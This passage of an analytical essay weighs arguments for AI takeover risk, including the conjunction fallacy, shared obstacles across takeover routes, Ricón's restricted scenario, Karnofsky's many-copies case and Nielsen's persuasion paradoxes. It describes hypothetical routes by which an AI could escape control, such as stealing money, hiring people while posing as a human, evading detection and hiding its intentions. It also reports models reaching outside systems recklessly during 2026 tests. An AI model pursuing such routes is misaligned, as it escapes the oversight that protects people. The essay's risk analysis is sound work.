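The second answer can't be more probable than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Some of them may have taken the first answer to mean that Linda is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the first answer to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still chose the second.

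Experts make the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to imagine.

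In *For FAI* ("friendly AI"), a doctoral student in materials science who posts as leplen accused people who warn about AI of relying on this effect. Superhuman AI *and* molecular nanotechnology must be less probable than superhuman AI alone, and leplen also thought nanotechnology was the less probable of the two. To leplen, the extra detail was unnecessary, because a smarter-than-human AI could take control by less exotic means. Leplen also thought it did harm, and "would have almost immediately dismissed" the whole movement as science fiction if the idea had come up before leplen trusted the people behind it.

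Yudkowsky responded by referring leplen to *Nanosystems*, with its many pages of physics. Leplen replied that the matter might be settled for Yudkowsky, but wasn't for his audience. Yudkowsky then complained that leplen had first called nanotechnology unsupported and, when shown support for it, switched to calling it bad publicity. The same confusion between a weak premise and an off-putting one ran through Ricón's thread nine years later. Leplen had raised both complaints in the original post but meant the second to be the point, as the post's full title suggests by asking whether nanotechnology is "putting our best foot forward".

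The complaint about nanotechnology is convincing as a point about publicity. A materials scientist is the kind of reader who could check the rest of the argument, and she will trust the speaker less after hearing a claim she finds very improbable. Logically, though, the complaint applies only to people who include nanotechnology in their conclusion. Someone who says "AI could take over, for instance by building nanomachines" is making a claim about AI in general, and the example doesn't make that claim any less probable. A listener who rejects the general claim because she finds the example absurd is inferring that a conclusion is false because a premise is false.

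A detailed story can sometimes be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that AI could take over by any means, mostly because he can't think how it would. He then hears about one particular way and, after checking it, gives it a 3% chance. He has to change one of these figures, and he should probably raise the first, since it was low mostly because he hadn't thought of that possibility.

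### Whether any one of many routes would do

One reply to leplen was that nanotechnology is only one of about a dozen powerful technologies that an AI might invent or use in a new way, so the chance that at least one of them would work is "pretty high". For example, if there are ten far-fetched routes to takeover, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

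The routes are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same obstacles could block most of them. An AI's preparations might attract attention whatever it was preparing. Most new technologies need experiments. People control the electricity, the factories and the computers that the AI runs on, and could turn some of them off.

Suppose that every route requires the AI to overcome one shared obstacle, such as avoiding detection. The table keeps each route's overall chance at 5% but changes how much of the difficulty comes from the shared obstacle:

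| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Chance that each route then works | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

In the middle row, adding more routes would barely raise the AI's chance of success. Even a hundred routes would give it only a 20% chance, because it has an 80% chance of failing at the obstacle they all share. A long list of routes therefore gives much less reason to expect success than it seems to if the routes could all fail for the same reason.

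Shared obstacles also make it more important to find out why an example fails. If nanotechnology wouldn't work because atoms stick together in inconvenient ways, that has no bearing on whether an AI could hack a power grid. But if it wouldn't work because the experiments would take years and somebody would notice, the same problem affects every other route that needs experiments. In the middle row, learning that one route fails should lower the chance that at least one of the other nine works to about 15%, whereas the chance would still be 37% if the routes were independent.

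The 5% figures are guesses too, and a believer can produce more routes by dividing one into several. But the many-routes reply does show that refuting nanotechnology alone isn't enough. To bring the total down to 1%, a doubter has to argue either that every route is very unlikely to work or that some shared obstacle would almost certainly stop them all.

### Doing without human industry

Critics also answer the many-routes reply by arguing that most of the alternatives don't do what nanotechnology was supposed to do. An AI that killed everyone with a disease or a nuclear war would soon lose its electricity, and nobody would be left to make new advanced chips, which currently takes suppliers all over the world. To survive without people, an AI would first have to replace its power supply and the chip industry, and Yudkowsky used self-copying machines to explain how it could do so quickly.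 If only two of the ten independent routes would make an AI self-sufficient, the chance that at least one of those two works is about 10%, rather than 40%.

*AGI Ruin* claims that an AI could gain power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure, which persuading or bribing people can't by itself provide. This is a strong objection to treating nanotechnology as a mere illustration, because the argument needs a premise about fast self-sufficiency even if that premise doesn't mention nanotechnology. Such a premise might be more credible without diamond-based nanomachines. For example, an AI might design new organisms or build compact robot factories. Either would still have to take over the work of mines, power stations and chip plants within a short time, which is the part most listeners find hard to believe.

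Someone can believe in extreme AI risk without believing that AIs would quickly become self-sufficient. Kokotajlo said that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, AIs would probably have better ways of taking over. They could wait while people built robots and put them to work throughout the economy, and would then control an industry that no longer needed human workers. An AI might also not care whether it survived, or might be reckless enough to act too early, and everyone could die even though its plan failed.

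Whether the premise is necessary therefore depends on the conclusion. Someone who claims that the first superintelligence will kill everyone within months, without warning, and then carry on by itself has to show that it could quickly replace human industry, but the weaker claim that AI could eventually end in catastrophe does not require this. The difference also matters in practice, because people would have time to notice a slow takeover and perhaps stop it.

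In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on nanotechnology than Yudkowsky did in *AGI Ruin*. Their general argument is that we can predict who will win without predicting how, as we can when a person plays chess against a strong program. They also tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, makes money, recruits human helpers and releases an engineered disease. The survivors come to depend on AI and robots to do the work of those who died. Far more advanced technology comes only later. They present the story as one possibility and expect actual events to differ.

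In the story, people help build the industry that later replaces them, so Sable doesn't need to invent a self-copying machine before it can act. This answers part of the critics' objection. But the story also adds details that a reader might doubt, such as that an AI could do all this undetected, or that people would hand over so much to machines in a crisis. The comparison with chess doesn't settle those doubts. A chess program has the same pieces as its opponent and a complete set of rules, while an AI would start with no physical resources of its own and would have to run experiments to get much of the information it needs about the world.

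## Arguing for AI risk from less disputed premises

When listeners reject nanotechnology as a premise, a speaker can defend it or see how much of the argument holds without it. Ricón took the premise out in *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on Nintil. He granted doubters nearly everything they ask for about future technology and argued that AI would still be dangerous.

### Ricón's restricted case

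The essay splits the usual argument into three claims: people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its goals will conflict with our survival, and it will win. Ricón thought researchers had written a great deal about the first two claims and little about the third. They often supported it by appealing to nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion. To test the third claim without that help, he supposed that:

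- nanotechnology can do nothing that living cells don't already do
- the AI can improve itself only a little
- it can manipulate people no better than the best human con artist
- science holds no more discoveries that would make it vastly more powerful.

That leaves speed, memory and planning. The AI thinks about 100 times as fast as a person, remembers all the public data it has taken in, and makes plans too complicated for people to work out in time. It doesn't need to be able to write poetry or fold clothes. Ricón compares it to a company the size of Google whose staff share thoughts instantly, forget nothing and think 100 times as fast. Real companies lose a lot of effort to meetings, specialisation and staff turnover. He thinks a company without those losses could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

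Ricón's scenarios use familiar means. The AI gets money online, through trade or theft, then poses as a human employer to hire people. Eventually it needs robots so that it no longer depends on people. Ricón admits that he isn't sure an AI could develop good robots without long trial and error and experts on site.

This version withstands some objections that seriously weaken others. The blogger Curtis Yarvin argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns because the world is unpredictable, just as nobody, however clever, can beat even odds on a fair coin. Ricón agrees, and for a while he thought this meant AI would not be risky. He changed his mind because an AI that predicts society no better than clever people do could still act much faster than they can. He also accepts the writer Kevin Kelly's point that thinking can't replace experiments. The AI in his scenario would therefore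 have to rent laboratories and hire staff, which would give people more time to notice it.

Ricón's argument still assumes a lot: that AGI arrives, that safety research has failed, and that somebody has given the system the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. The first is less controversial than it sounds, since even the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration mostly accepted something close to it. But they doubted that an AI would turn hostile, and Ricón's argument gives them no reason to think it would, because he assumes a hostile goal in order to ask whether such an AI would win.

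On that second question, Ricón thought the language models of 2022 were most likely safe to scale up. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued that ordinary training without specific precautions would probably lead to systems that deceive their developers and take over. Ricón replied that such a system would need a concept of itself as a model in training, and that training was extremely unlikely to produce that concept.

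In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) later judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no evidence of goals beyond those tasks. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence for the premise that safety measures can fail than for the premise that an AI would be hostile.

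Ricón concluded that AI risk is worth taking seriously. He offered $1,000 to anyone who could convince him that there was no reasonable concern, and didn't expect to have to pay. He called putting the risk at about 0% "an unhinged position", but thought it hard to convince anyone who doesn't start with the right priors that catastrophe is more than 50% likely.

### Human-level AI in large numbers

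Ricón still assumes an AI that plans better than any person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, doesn't assume even that in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. He supposes that each AI can do roughly what a person working from a computer can do, and that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves why they would do so to other posts.

These AIs could win because there could be so many of them. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge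 population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

Ricón objects that this counts calculations and ignores memory. By his figures, the language model GPT-3 was trained on 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips could do enough calculations to run 125,000 copies at once, but each copy takes up 350 gigabytes, so there is room for only about 90. He grants that better engineering might raise the number a hundredfold.

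If memory limits reduced Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies by the same proportion, the result would be about 200,000 copies, or 20 million with the hundredfold gain. That gain is realistic because a company can serve many users at once from a single loaded copy of a model. The 20 million figure also matches Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's current chips. Karnofsky's estimate is probably too high for the first such system, but the AIs would still far outnumber the staff of any company.

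The objection barely weakens the conclusion, as Ricón himself says. He thinks one sufficiently fast and capable system would be enough, however many copies it consists of. A doubter may find it harder to accept that millions of AIs would coordinate against people without giving themselves away. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people can quickly go from obeying to fighting once they see a chance of winning. Copies of one model would presumably share its goals, so they should find it easier to coordinate than human rebels do. They would also share its weaknesses, so developers who caught one copy plotting would know to suspect the rest.

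People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. Both are easier to believe than self-copying nanomachines, but they take time and can go wrong.

### What the weaker premises can support

On his blog Nintil, Ricón calls the risk from an AI without the "sci-fi" powers "strictly smaller" than the risk from one that improves itself recursively. He also considers this more limited scenario more likely than a fast takeoff that leads to nanobots. Both claims can be true, because a weaker AI is less dangerous but more likely to exist.

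Suppose a woman gives a 5% chance to AI having any of the disputed powers. She thinks a hostile AGI would defeat humanity 80% of the time with them and 10% of the time without. Her overall credence that a hostile AGI would win should be:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135

An argument that relied on the disputed powers could support only 0.04 of this. The other 0.095 comes from the restricted scenario. Her figure would fall only to 0.1 if she became certain that the powers were impossible, and it would rise if she came to believe in them. So she doesn't have to believe Ricón's supposition that nanotechnology is impossible, since it is a concession to the other side. As long as extra powers wouldn't make a hostile AI less dangerous, her figure can't fall below 0.1, whatever she thinks of them.

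That minimum applies only if AGI is hostile. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, she must multiply three probabilities: that AGI arrives, that it becomes hostile and escapes control if it arrives, and that it wins if it escapes. If she puts the first two at 90% and 10%, the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.135, or about 1.2%.

The table shows how probable the three steps must be, on average, to support conclusions of different strengths. The thresholds are rough, and people disagree about how large a risk must be to be worth taking seriously.

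| Conclusion | Average probability needed per step | Premises that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Worth taking seriously (1% or more) | 22% | Ricón's or Karnofsky's, with some chance that AGI arrives and turns hostile |
| Likely (50% or more) | 79% | AGI is coming, attempts to make it safe will probably fail, and people probably won't be able to stop it |
| Near certain (95% or more) | 98% | All of the above with hardly any doubt, and something that leaves people almost no chance to respond |

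Speed, memory and planning can't support 98% for the last step. Ricón's AI needs money, hired staff, data centres and time, and people might notice it at any stage. In his view, the odds of its winning are not fixed. They depend, for example, on how well companies secure the few data centres large enough to run it. (The same AI in seventeenth-century London could do very little.)

Rapid takeoff or advanced nanotechnology would remove most of those chances. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain therefore can't replace these premises with Ricón's and keep the same conclusion. Karnofsky's main scenario is a possible substitute. In it, people put AIs in charge of companies, robots and weapons because doing so is profitable, and the AIs wait until they can't lose. But this scenario also needs a disputed premise, that the AIs would hide their intentions for as long as necessary.

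The middle row depends mostly on whether AGI would be hostile, which neither writer tries to establish. A reader who gives AGI a 90% probability and is certain that a hostile AGI would win would still need to give hostility at least 56% to reach 50% overall.

An argument for AI risk can avoid the premise of a hostile AI by assuming a hostile person instead. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether there are undiscovered "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy ways to end humanity. If there are, an AI that did exactly as it was told might find one for somebody who wanted it. Such people exist; some leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attracted more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about an apocalypse. In a later talk, Nielsen, a physicist by training, argues that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that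 AI poses no existential risk.

This argument also has a disputed premise, because nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen (2024) suspects in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that economists doubt it more than physicists and chemists do because they have less intuition for what may be undiscovered in the physical world. An economist could reply that physicists have a weaker grasp of how societies cope with new dangers. A listener who finds hostile people easier to imagine than hostile machines may still prefer this version.

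### Describing a catastrophe concretely

Ricón also wanted scenarios that people could picture. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk whose transcript appeared in 2019, Garfinkel (2018) had complained that most arguments for an AI catastrophe relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power, and on toy examples. In the best-known one, a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so.

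Garfinkel found it hard to say how much evidence such a story provides, or to match it to real AI. The factory owner's system is already extremely capable when somebody gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually choose the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes capable while learning from it. These systems also learn things nobody can define precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't learn human preferences. Garfinkel did not think these points were decisive, and still considered AI safety a promising field to work in.

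Ricón's scenarios make it easier to picture what a hostile AI might do, but they don't explain how realistic training would produce one, which Garfinkel also wanted to know. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he found some newer arguments plausible but hard to evaluate, because nobody had yet set them out at length.

Nielsen thinks that some of this vagueness is unavoidable, and describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that hinder anyone trying to settle the question.

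The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to publish a detailed plan for causing one, but this would make a catastrophe more likely. An AI investor complained to Nielsen that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathises but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. The danger of publishing a plan is a good reason for silence, but listeners shouldn't treat that silence as evidence of AI risk, because they can't tell whether a speaker is hiding a plan or has none. Speakers can still support the harmless steps of their argument in public, for instance by showing that an AI can run a business unsupervised, and show the dangerous steps to a few experts whom doubters trust.

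The second paradox is that a convincing argument that a catastrophe is coming may prevent it. If physicists had shown around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Suppose an argument establishes that the risk from AI is 50% if nobody responds. If there is an 80% chance that people respond, and their response would cut the risk to 5%, someone who accepts the argument should put the risk at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. The argument is still correct, because it only covers what happens if nobody responds. But someone who says that doom is nearly certain overall also has to argue that people won't respond in time, or that responding wouldn't help.

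Nielsen's third paradox is that if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Stories about superintelligence therefore tend to understate what it could do. This matters less to Ricón, who wants to establish a minimum, but he faces a different question. If hired staff and stolen money are enough to threaten humanity, why has no human group done it? He would answer that no group has had the speed, memory and coordination of his imaginary company. That is reasonable, but those advantages are hard to convey in a story, where every step looks like something a person could do.

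Nielsen grants that demanding details is reasonable. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would sustain a chain reaction and what the government should do. But the paradoxes also hinder people who argue that AI is safe, because they can't examine a plan that nobody will publish or rule out one that nobody has thought of.

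### Arguing from premises that are not one's own reasons

Ricón believes in his restricted scenario more than in the alternatives, so the essay gives his own reasons for concern. Others might use the same argument only because it is persuasive. For example, a man might put the risk of catastrophe at 90% because he expects a rapid takeoff and nanotechnology, but talk to a newcomer about speed, memory and planning because he knows that nanotechnology would put her off.

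Someone who argues for AI risk from less disputed premises isn't lying if he believes those premises and thinks they support his conclusion. A doctor who worries about a patient's lungs may talk about the price of cigarettes because the patient cares about that. A newcomer can check the argument for herself, and its strength doesn't depend on why he chose it.

He can still mislead her. If she learns that he puts the risk at 90%, she may assume that this argument persuaded him, and that she would reach 90% too if she understood it better. The argument alone might have convinced him of only a 2% risk. He might also get her to agree that the risk is worth taking seriously, then treat that as agreement to drastic measures that he would defend only by appealing to near-certain doom.

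Her objections also can't change his mind, because he never relied on the argument. If she refutes it and he produces another, she may reasonably suspect that no objection would move him. Garfinkel similarly warns that if a community's interest in AI risk stays constant while its reasons keep changing, this "justification drift" may be a sign of motivated reasoning. It can also be innocent, since people ought to abandon bad arguments and look for better ones. A useful test is whether the community's members became less confident when an argument they had relied on failed.

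The man could avoid most of these problems by making the concession openly. He could tell her that he thinks advanced nanotechnology is possible but that she needn't agree, and that without it he would put the risk at 2%. Ricón comes close to this on Nintil by listing everything he sets aside. In Aristotle's debates the questioner didn't need to explain this, because both speakers knew he was arguing from whatever the answerer would grant. A newcomer to AI risk has no such understanding with the person talking to her. But the man was trying to keep her trust, and she may trust him less if he mentions nanotechnology at all, even as something she can reject.
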